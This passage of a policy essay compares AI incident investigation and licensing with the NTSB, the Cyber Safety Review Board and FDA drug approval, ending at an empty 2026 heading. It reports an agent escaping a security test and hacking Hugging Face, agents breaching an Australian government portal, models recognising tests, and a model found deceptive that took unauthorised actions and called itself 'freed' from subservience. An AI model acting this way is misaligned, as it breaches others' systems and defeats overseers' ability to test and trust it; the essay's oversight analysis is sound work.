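Silent updates are a simpler problem. A developer can change a model, its standing instructions or its safety filters without changing the name that customers see, so a hospital may not know that its model has changed since the day before. Old versions are cheap to store. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which costs less than $100 a month, though the developer must also keep the software needed to run it. The EU's AI Act has part of the right rule for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

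Investigators also need to know that the saved model is the one that was running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews ways to prove this, such as attaching a cryptographic certificate to each output. Ansari estimates these certificates need roughly five to ten years of research, while a less ambitious check built into the chips could be ready in two or three. Until then, an investigator would have to compare the company's records with someone else's, as the NTSB did with Volvo's.

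Private data is the hardest of the three because the most useful logs are often the most sensitive. A prompt may contain a patient's notes or a company's unreleased accounts, and some business customers pay for a service that keeps no logs. Companies should have to keep logs for a few months, preserve the relevant ones when an incident comes to light, and let investigators read them in a secure room. Requiring them to store everything for years would create a large new target for hackers. Customers could still opt out of logging for ordinary chat, but an agent that can act on outside systems should always leave a record. Investigators would have to publish less than the NTSB does, since a full account of how an agent broke into a computer would help other attackers.

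Asking the model why it acted as it did is a poor substitute for logs because, as Ansari notes, the reasoning a model displays may not match the computation behind its answer. Staff can say what they expected the model to do and whether anyone had warned that it might do something else.

### OpenAI's agent and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a security test and set off a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models (Henrys, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*). The test was an internal evaluation that encouraged models to exploit security flaws, and the agent used a model that OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

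An outside investigator could not rerun this case without OpenAI's help, because nobody else had the model. The investigator would also need a sealed copy of the test environment, as a rerun on the open internet might repeat the breach. There should at least be two sets of logs, since OpenAI and Hugging Face would each have recorded activity on their own systems.

The configuration probably matters most. OpenAI had asked the model to look for weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than usual, so it is not very surprising that the model found some. An investigator following the NTSB's approach in Tempe would spend less time on why the model attacked and more on why the barriers failed, who was watching, and whether anybody had tested the barriers against a model this capable.

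OpenAI says it investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Senator Josh Hawley nonetheless opened his own inquiry in September, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI's report leaves out, though it may well be accurate, since the company's engineers know the system better than any outsider. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, writes that AI companies largely control the investigation and public reporting of such incidents, and set the terms on which outside testers get access. A company also has little reason to examine its regulators. Uber commissioned reviews of itself after the Tempe crash, but the criticism of Arizona and NHTSA came from the NTSB.

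A second case shows why logs must be kept long after an incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and, according to Australia's prime minister, told the government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox. If either side had deleted its logs after 30 days, much of the evidence would have been lost before anyone knew of the breach.

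### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States had a board for investigating serious computer failures until January 2025. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021 and modeled it on the NTSB, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 as the Cyber Safety Review Board, with 15 part-time members from government and industry.

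The board published three reports. In July 2022 it reported on a serious flaw in Log4j, free software built into many other programs, and warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. A year later it explained how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers, had used fairly simple methods to break into large companies. It recommended that companies stop relying on text messages to confirm who is logging in.

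The third and most important report, published in April 2024, covered an intrusion in which hackers linked to China stole a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of senior US officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, but it acknowledged to the board that it had no evidence for part of that account, and corrected it publicly months later. The episode is probably the best argument for having an outside investigator examine AI incidents, because Microsoft's engineers had the technical advantage and the company still left the public with the wrong impression.

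The Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, so it relied on cooperation. Some of its members worked for companies that competed with the ones under review. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing on these problems. The board also had too much freedom to choose its cases, whereas the NTSB must investigate a fatal airline crash even if the findings might be awkward. Biden's order told the board to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had entered government networks through a software update, but it never published a review of that attack.

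In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Homeland Security Department's advisory committees, including this board. The board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, and never finished. An executive order had created the board, so the administration did not need Congress to end it.

### Two bills for a new board

Two bills in Congress proposed a replacement in the autumn of 2026. Senator Ed Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, the bill DiMolfetta reported on. The table draws on Johnson's article, two ExecutiveGov articles (including *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*) and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA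 Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 24 September 2026, in the Senate | 18 November 2026, in the House |
| Where the board would sit | In an independent body that coordinates with the commerce secretary | Inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security |
| Members | Five, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with at most three from one party | Under membership and conflict-of-interest rules in the bill |
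| Getting evidence | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information; the articles mention no subpoena power |
| Near misses | Covered, with a voluntary and anonymised reporting system | The articles mention only major incidents |
| Opening a case | The board reviews major incidents, near misses and failures of oversight | A majority vote, using published criteria |
| Fault and liability | None assigned | None assigned |

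The House and Senate bills are separate proposals with different sponsors and designs. Neither had passed either chamber by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Luttrell did not run for re-election, so another member would have to reintroduce his bill. Markey's may have better prospects in the next Congress because, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. But committee chairs are already competing over who will oversee AI, and Trump could veto either bill.

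Markey's design is the closer of the two to the NTSB. Its board could compel companies to hand over logs, and it could examine CISA from outside the agency. Either bill would improve on the old board by establishing the new one in law, though the NTSB's experience shows that a president may still remove individual members.

Lawmakers would also need to define an incident carefully. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the case that prompted it. Markey's board would look mainly at federal systems and critical infrastructure, and lawyers could dispute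 whether Hugging Face counts as either. It would be simpler to give a board jurisdiction whenever an agent reaches a system that the agent's developer had no permission to enter, wherever the episode began.

### Should incident reports be kept out of court?

Both bills follow the NTSB in assigning no liability. The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, whose work Ansari discusses, argues for separating AI incident reports from liability, as aviation does to encourage witnesses to talk. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) makes the same argument for robots. It notes that many companies in dangerous industries keep their safety teams separate from managers and disciplinary proceedings so that staff will speak openly.

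Victims have good reason to be suspicious of confidential incident reports. A person harmed by an AI system often can't see the prompt, the logs or the test results, and a company could try to keep them all secret by attaching them to such a report. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that takes the opposite approach. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Hawley argues that companies will keep their products safe if they have to pay for the damage. The newsletter decadeseven adds that the prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to test products and investigate failures before any case reaches court.

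The conflict is smaller than it looks if the law protects only the investigators' report and not the facts behind it, as it does for the NTSB. In the Tempe case, Uber settled with the woman's relatives within two weeks, long before the NTSB finished, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, which many people thought unfair given what the NTSB found about the company, but the NTSB's rules did not prevent a prosecution.

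A more serious objection is that aviation has a separate system for compensating victims. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must pay up to about $200,000 for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight, even if nobody proves negligence. This makes it easier to accept an investigation that blames nobody. AI has no equivalent, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may not make clear who is liable when an agent hacks somebody. If Congress copied the protection for reports without settling who pays, victims would be worse off than airline passengers.

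An AI law could protect employees who report a problem, and keep the investigators' analysis and interview notes out of civil suits. It should leave the original logs and test results available to courts, since those existed before any report was written. A company that deleted its logs or hid an incident should lose all protection. The threat of prison for executives, which Senator Chris Murphy emphasised when the liability bill was announced, would still make some witnesses cautious. Subpoena power would only partly solve this problem, because witnesses can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them.

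### Harms without a single accident

Critics of the comparison say many of AI's harms are too diffuse for this kind of inquiry. A crash happens at a particular time and place, but a biased hiring program may harm thousands of people who never learn why they were rejected. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) raises the related difficulty that aviation accidents happen in a well-defined setting, while AI can be used almost anywhere.

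The criticism is right about bias that appears only in statistics. Suppose a lender's model considers 1,000 qualified applicants from each of two groups and rejects 200 from the first and 300 from the second. Bias may account for about 100 of the second group's rejections, but nobody can tell which ones. An investigator could study one rejected application for months and find a plausible reason for the decision.

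Other diffuse harms are visible in a single case. From 2015 Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to claim money back from people on benefits. The program did not use machine learning. It spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job appeared to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits, and received a demand for repayment. The method was the same for everybody, so examining one case well could reveal the flaw. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that such debts had no proper basis. The government did not appeal, few people saw the decisions, and the scheme continued until late 2019. By then it had affected more than 400,000 people. A royal commission with the power to compel witnesses reported on it in 2023.

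Investigators of statistical bias need to study many cases together. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes between finding the causes of one incident and looking for patterns across many. The NTSB does both. In 2018 it examined 15 fatal pedestrian crashes as a group and made 11 recommendations. Several dealt with matters such as headlights and road design, where a single crash might not have revealed a wider problem.

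AI investigators would have one advantage here over the NTSB, which can't repeat a flight under the same conditions. An investigator with a saved hiring model could resubmit every application with only the names changed and count how many decisions were different. That requires the full set of applications, and often information about race or disability that the company has avoided collecting. It also requires somebody to start the inquiry when no single event has made the news. Neither bill deals with this, because both are about cybersecurity. A board covering all of AI would need the power to open a study based on complaints or statistics, and to demand records of ordinary decisions as well as failures.

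## How is a drug licensed?

Accident investigators begin work after a failure, but a drug regulator can stop a product before anyone buys it. Congress gave the FDA this power in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing it for toxicity. The company had dissolved the drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze, and over 100 people died, many of them children, according to *Part II* of the FDA's official history. A 1938 law then made manufacturers show that a new drug was safe. But the drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Companies also routinely sent unapproved drugs to doctors to try on patients. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide, a sedative, in this way, even though the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it because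 its safety data were incomplete. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The scandal revived a stalled bill that also dealt with whether drugs worked. Since 1962 manufacturers have had to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and they can't sell it until the FDA approves it.

### From animal tests to the label

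A developer first gives the drug to animals to find out which doses are poisonous and what damage they do. It then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people, and sends the animal results, manufacturing details and a trial plan. The FDA has 30 days to review the request. It can put the trial on hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, but it more often suggests improvements. The table gives typical figures from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for the public.

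| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Find the doses people can tolerate and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs that the drug works, and plan phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works, and find less common side effects | 25% to 30% |

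On these figures, only about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Good results in phase 2 are often misleading. In 2017 the FDA published 22 cases in which a product looked promising in phase 2 but failed in phase 3. Fourteen did not work, one was unsafe, and seven were both ineffective and unsafe.

In a typical phase 3 trial, a computer randomly assigns patients to the new drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know who is taking which. The two groups should then be alike in everything except the drug, so a difference in their health must come from the drug or from luck. To limit the role of luck, the FDA usually wants a result so strong that a useless drug would achieve it only one time in 40. For decades it also wanted two such trials, and a useless drug would pass both only about once in 1,600 attempts.

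In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a deputy wrote that requiring one trial instead of two would become the agency's "default position", according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). About 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the previous five years had already needed only one study, so the change was smaller than it sounds. Makary has since resigned, and the agency has had only acting heads since May, according to Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (2026).

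Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 adopts the new default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says it does, while Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) finds no explicit endorsement of it. Either way, a company with one trial would also need confirmatory evidence, such as trials of closely related drugs.

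According to Arnold & Porter, the draft also recognises that one trial may not be enough when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 10 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. Nine working drugs pass, along with about two of the 90 useless ones, so roughly a fifth of the drugs that pass don't work. If half of the 100 drugs worked, that share would be under 3%.

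When the trials are finished, the company sends the FDA an application containing all its studies and data, including any disappointing results. The review team has 6 to 10 months to decide, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. Doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists each examine their own part, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or missing data. The Harvard physician Aaron Kesselheim says in The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions* that reviewers typically analyse the material from scratch so that the company's presentation doesn't sway them.

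In difficult cases the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts and a patient representative, which also hears from the public. The agency doesn't have to consult the committee or follow its advice. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, complained that the FDA had been avoiding advisory committee meetings.

The reviewers also have to weigh benefit against risk, because every drug has side effects. A cancer drug that damages the heart of one patient in 50 might be acceptable if it adds a year to most patients' lives, but a hay fever pill with the same risk would not be. FDA's draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), adds that a riskier drug may need both a larger benefit and stronger evidence of it.

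The FDA and the company then agree on the label, which lists the drug's approved uses, doses and warnings. The approval covers only those uses, and the company may not promote the drug for any others. Doctors may still prescribe it for other uses, including diseases for which nobody has tested it.

### Faster routes

The FDA approves some drugs on provisional evidence. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that should predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check that they do, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. When a disease progresses slowly, patients can get a drug years earlier this way, but until the trial is finished they take it without knowing whether it will help.

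Priority review shortens the FDA's target review time by four months, according to GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), without lowering the standard of evidence. A pilot programme announced in 2025 aims for decisions within one to two months on drugs that meet a national priority. Kesselheim doubts that the FDA has enough staff to work that quickly without making its reviews less thorough.

### Why a veto produces evidence

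In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this kind of system approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. The regulator needs the tests to make an informed decision, and it needs the power to refuse because a company could otherwise run a weak study, publish it and carry on selling.

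Suppose a good drug brings society a benefit of 100 and a bad one does harm of 300. If *p* is the chance that a drug is good, the average benefit of approving it is 100*p* − 300(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. If a company's drug has a 60% chance of being good, launching it now would do society a net harm of 60 on average. But the company would make a profit of 40 whether the drug was good or bad, so it would want to launch immediately.

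A disclosure rule would make the company publish what it already knows, but would give it little reason to find out more. Suppose another trial costs 20, and good drugs pass it 90% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. This drug has a 62% chance of passing. The company would make 40 by selling the drug without the trial, but would expect a profit of only about 5 if it ran the trial and had to abandon the drug on a failure. It would therefore skip the trial unless a regulator could veto the sale. With a veto, skipping the trial would earn it nothing, so it pays for the trial. A pass raises the chance that the drug is good to 87%, which is enough for approval. On average, society gains 30 before the cost of the trial, instead of losing 60 if the drug is sold without it.

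Disclosure could work better if buyers refused drugs with poor evidence. Doctors and insurers do reject some drugs that the FDA has approved, and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls them a second line of defence. But before 1962, their scrutiny was not enough to keep ineffective drugs off the market. The FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products that it had allowed onto the market on safety evidence alone, and found that more than 1,000 did not work for their stated uses.

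A veto also affects how a company behaves between applications. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the newest drugs tend to earn the most, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on the FDA's future decisions. This dependence gives the company a reason to protect its reputation with the agency, which a one-off fine would not do.

### What the tests cost

Most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments, not the regulator's decision. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median phase 3 trial behind a newly approved drug cost $19 million. A whole research programme costs far more, because most drugs fail. Joseph DiMasi and two colleagues estimated in 2016 that each approved drug cost companies $2.6 billion. Nearly half of that was the return investors gave up while their money was tied up for years. Critics think the figure is too high,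 partly because it relies on companies' confidential data.

According to Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. Javorsky supports the FDA as a model but thinks regulators' growing fear of risk is a key reason for rising costs. Regulation can't explain the whole decline, because researchers found many of the easier drugs first and a new medicine has to compete with all the good ones already available.

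These costs favour large companies. Suppose a small company in the example above had to pay 26 for the same trial because its investors demand a higher return. It would expect to lose about 1, so it would drop the drug, even though the trial would be worth 30 to society. The FDA also charges more than $4 million to review a full application, although a small company can get the fee waived for its first application.

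*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, presents a mathematical model in which the company knows more about its drug than the regulator does. In the model, large firms have the advantage when testing is short, because the regulator is more likely to approve their bad drugs and to reject good ones from small firms. The pattern reverses when testing is long, perhaps partly because a small firm that keeps paying for expensive tests appears confident in its drug.

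### Delay and error

A regulator can hold back a good drug or approve a bad one. The public is much more likely to notice a bad approval, because patients harmed by a drug can point to it, whereas the family of someone who died waiting for a drug may never know it existed. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. New drugs also became rarer in Britain around that time, so the law probably caused only part of the fall.

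Before 1992, the FDA took 21 to 29 months on average to reach a decision, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). That year Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster decisions had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had cost them at most 56,000. These estimates are good evidence that the old delays did more harm than good, but they are little help in judging whether the FDA could safely ask for less proof.

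Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. Harvard Magazine reports that these were not inherently riskier kinds of drugs, which suggests that rushed reviews caused the problems. FDA staff disputed the data.

The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. In a 2019 study, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared the harm from approving useless drugs with the harm from rejecting good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated that the FDA should accept about a one-in-four chance of approving a useless drug, ten times its usual limit. For prostate cancer, it should be about twice as strict as usual.

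Some evidence on wrongful approval comes from drugs that took the accelerated route. Ian Liu, Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed up 46 such approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, companies had shown a clinical benefit in only 20 cases, but the FDA had given full approval in 29. The 26 approvals without a demonstrated benefit weren't necessarily mistakes, since some trials were unfinished, but patients had been taking those drugs for years without good evidence that they helped.

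The most disputed recent case is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The company stopped two phase 3 trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. When more data came in, one trial showed that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%, while the other showed no benefit. In November 2020, 10 of the 11 members of an FDA advisory committee voted against treating the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

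The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, using the accelerated route on the grounds that the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Three committee members resigned, including Kesselheim. About a third of patients on the high dose had developed swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, so few patients received it. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 before finishing the confirmatory trial.

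The FDA's defenders can point to lecanemab, a similar drug that won full approval in 2023 after slowing decline by 27% in a large trial. The effect was small, but it suggests that clearing amyloid can help some patients. The FDA may have been right that aducanumab could work, but by approving the drug early, the agency gave up its best means of making Biogen test whether it did.

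## Could AI models be licensed as drugs are?

A government that licensed AI models as it licenses drugs would make developers test each new model, and could block its release if the results were poor. In the summer of 2026 the US government began deciding when some frontier models could go on sale, but it had no licensing law and published no standard. That episode is good evidence of how licensing can go wrong, but weaker evidence about whether a properly designed licence would work.

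### The case for a licence

Tutt made an early proposal in *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article that compares machine-learned programs with drugs. Chemists often can't predict what a new molecule will do in the body. Pfizer, for example, was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug treats erectile dysfunction. Tutt argued that learned algorithms are also hard to predict, and that lawsuits would be too slow to prevent serious harm.

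Tutt wanted a new federal agency that could set standards, require disclosure and, for the most dangerous algorithms, forbid sale without approval. The agency would rank algorithms by how predictable they are, and most would not be regulated. Disclosure might mean telling customers how well a product works and which errors it is most likely to make. The agency could attach conditions to its approval. For example, it might approve a driving system for highways only, and penalise a company that sold it for city streets.

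One of Tutt's sample standards shows how much testing approval might require. A company would have to prove with 95% confidence that its self-driving car would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012. Proving this on real roads would take about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12 years to cover that distance. A company could save time by using simulations or releasing the cars gradually, but the regulator would have to trust the simulator or let the public take part in the test.

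*Safe before sale*, a 2023 report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applied the idea to general-purpose models. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote it, said in an interview that the FDA's oversight is stricter for riskier and newer products, gives officials wide access to a company's information, and starts long before a product is finished. Dunlop most emphasized the burden of proof. A drug company has to show the regulator that its product is safe, whereas staff at Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had agreed with developers to examine some models early, would have to find any danger themselves.

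The AI Now Institute, which brought together experts on the FDA and on AI, was more cautious. It concluded in a memo that FDA methods fit best where a product has a definite use, because a regulator can then check whether it works. Officials may be unable to list a general-purpose model's possible harms in advance. The institute also wanted developers to give evidence of benefits, since a regulator can't judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefits.

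In autumn 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said on a podcast that developers should have to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe. Drug companies do this for their drugs with "about $1 billion worth of work", he said, and he called such a requirement "the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

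Approval already exists for AI with a single medical job, and the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. It is much harder to say whether licensing could work for frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell ask what makes approval possible for drugs and how far AI shares those features.

### A product that keeps changing

A drug is the same molecule in every pill, so doctors can learn something about how it will affect the next million patients from a trial on a few thousand. But developers and customers can change an AI model after it has been tested. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and this can weaken its safeguards or give it new skills. They can also connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a company's payment system. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval,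 and whether evidence about one version still applies to the next.

The FDA already regulates AI medical devices that change after approval. It lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes, including the tests that each change must pass. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan for a frontier model could cover routine retraining, while adding a tool that let the model spend money or run code on other people's computers would need a new review. But the plan would bind only the developer, not a customer who fine-tuned the model to remove its safeguards.

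*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses. This approach avoids disputes about when a changed model counts as a new one, and it is closer to bank supervision than to drug licensing. It could also be combined with licensing, with a regulator examining the whole company and major releases still requiring the regulator's approval.

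A model can also be dangerous before its release. A drug that fails in trials usually goes unused, but a thief can copy an unreleased model, and its developer can use it internally. The agent that set off the Hugging Face breach used an unreleased OpenAI model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, or for operating the data centre used for one. The nearest equivalent in drug law is the FDA's power to stop a trial before the first volunteer takes the drug.

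### Who would need a licence?

Identifying the main developers is easier than defining the product. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also developing frontier models. An American regulator could oversee six companies far more easily than the FDA oversees the whole drug industry. Carpenter and Ezell expected the high cost of training to keep the number of developers small, but warned that more efficient methods could allow many smaller organisations to enter the field, with less capacity to run tests and write reports.

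Deployers, such as banks and hospitals, are a bigger problem because they can make a model more dangerous through the tools and data they connect, but usually know less than the developer about how it works. Drug regulators don't have to watch every patient, because doctors and pharmacists control who gets a prescription medicine and can lose their licences for misusing that power. Nobody has a comparable role in deciding who may use a frontier model or for what.

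So a frontier licence would probably have to cover the developer's model and leave sensitive uses to other regulators. In the interview, Dunlop suggested that a central body oversee general-purpose models and existing agencies oversee the applications that companies build on them. A hospital's diagnostic tool would still need the FDA's approval, even if it ran on a licensed model.

### Tests that a model may recognise

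Drug regulators know where to look for many possible harms. New drugs often damage the liver, for instance, and doctors can detect this with a blood test. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, there is 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 1,000.

AI regulators can't estimate the odds of the harms they fear most. They can describe a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, but they have no record of AI carrying out such attacks. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from risk, where people know the probabilities. There may also be harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI.

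Models that recognise tests are a problem for red-teaming and a bigger one for licensing. In a drug trial, 3,000 good results are informative about future patients because a patient's liver reacts to the drug in the same way during the trial as afterwards. If a model can tell a test from real work, 3,000 good results show only how it behaves when it detects a test, and repeating the test would not fix this. More realistic scenarios and access to the model's internals can help, but neither yet gives a regulator nearly as much confidence as a large drug trial does.

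Tests are still worth running, because a bad result is more informative than a good one. Entrepreneur reports that OpenAI held back a model in autumn 2026 after tests found that it was deceptive and took actions users had not authorised. In one case during training, the model wrote in notes summarising its work that it was "freed" and should "feel no obligation to be subservient." OpenAI said such behaviour was extremely rare. A regulator with those results would have had good reason to refuse a licence. But a regulator also has to decide when to grant one, and clean results are weaker evidence for that, because the model might be safe or might be better at recognising tests.

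A licence for an AI model could also offer only limited assurance. An approved drug comes with a label that lists, for doctors, roughly how often each known side effect occurred in the trials. An accurate label for a frontier model would list the dangerous tasks that testers had tried, how hard they had tried, and what they had not been able to check. That would help a hospital choose a model, but it would be much weaker than a finding that the model is safe.

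### Seeing the tests and stopping everyone else

A drug company would struggle to hide a clinical trial, because it needs the FDA's permission, hospitals, doctors and hundreds of patients. But a few employees can test an AI model in an afternoon without telling anyone. Without strict rules on record-keeping, a developer could run 20 tests and send the regulator only the three with the best results. Training is easier to detect, because the largest runs use huge amounts of computing power, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies supplying that power could report those runs. A regulator might therefore know that a new model existed but not how it had performed in tests.

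The US government is poorly equipped to examine even the tests it can see. Its main civilian testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research. The article also cites two former officials who said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Stein put the FDA's staff at 18,000 in 2023 and did not think an AI regulator would need nearly that many. But it would need far more people than the centre can pay for now, and they would need protection from political pressure.

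A licensing system also has to stop people who never apply for a licence. Drug regulators get help from insurers, which generally won't pay for unapproved medicines, and from police, who shut down illegal producers. Neither would help much against a model whose weights anyone can download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints. A regulator also can't recall a stolen model the way the FDA can have a bad batch of pills removed from pharmacies.

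Foreign developers are outside a national regulator's reach. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, for example, develop frontier models in China. If the US licensed only its own companies, customers abroad and some Americans could turn to Chinese models.

Carpenter and Ezell note that fears of a race to the bottom proved wrong for drugs. European countries once had looser rules than the US but moved towards the American standard, and many observers now think Europe is stricter. Stein adds that India raised its drug standards to get European and American regulators to accept its approvals. These examples are more encouraging for AI models that companies sell than for models they give away. A company that wants American customers has a reason to meet American rules, while a developer with no American sales has much less to lose.

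### Could governments build the missing conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems rule out approval for good. Some of the conditions that make drug licensing possible did not exist before the FDA. From 1906 federal officials could inspect drugs and remove bad ones from sale, but they gained the power to block drugs before they were sold only through the laws of 1938 and 1962, as pharmacologists and statisticians developed better trials. The law also helped make drugs identifiable products by defining what counts as a new drug, and it made testing visible by requiring companies to tell the FDA about drugs under study.

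Governments could follow a similar path with AI by first making developers register their largest models and report their tests, then using what they learned to design a licence. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this approach is weak because the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from. The FDA's powers grew out of disasters that killed or injured many people but left the country able to pass a better law.

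Congress could supply some of the missing conditions by law. It could require developers to keep all their test results and cloud companies to report large training runs, and officials could start checking within a year or two. Other conditions need a scientific advance, such as a test that a highly capable model won't recognise as a test, and no legislature can set a date for that. Until such a test exists, the most defensible licence would let a regulator refuse a model that had shown a specified dangerous ability without adequate safeguards, but would not certify other models as safe.

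### What the US did in 2026

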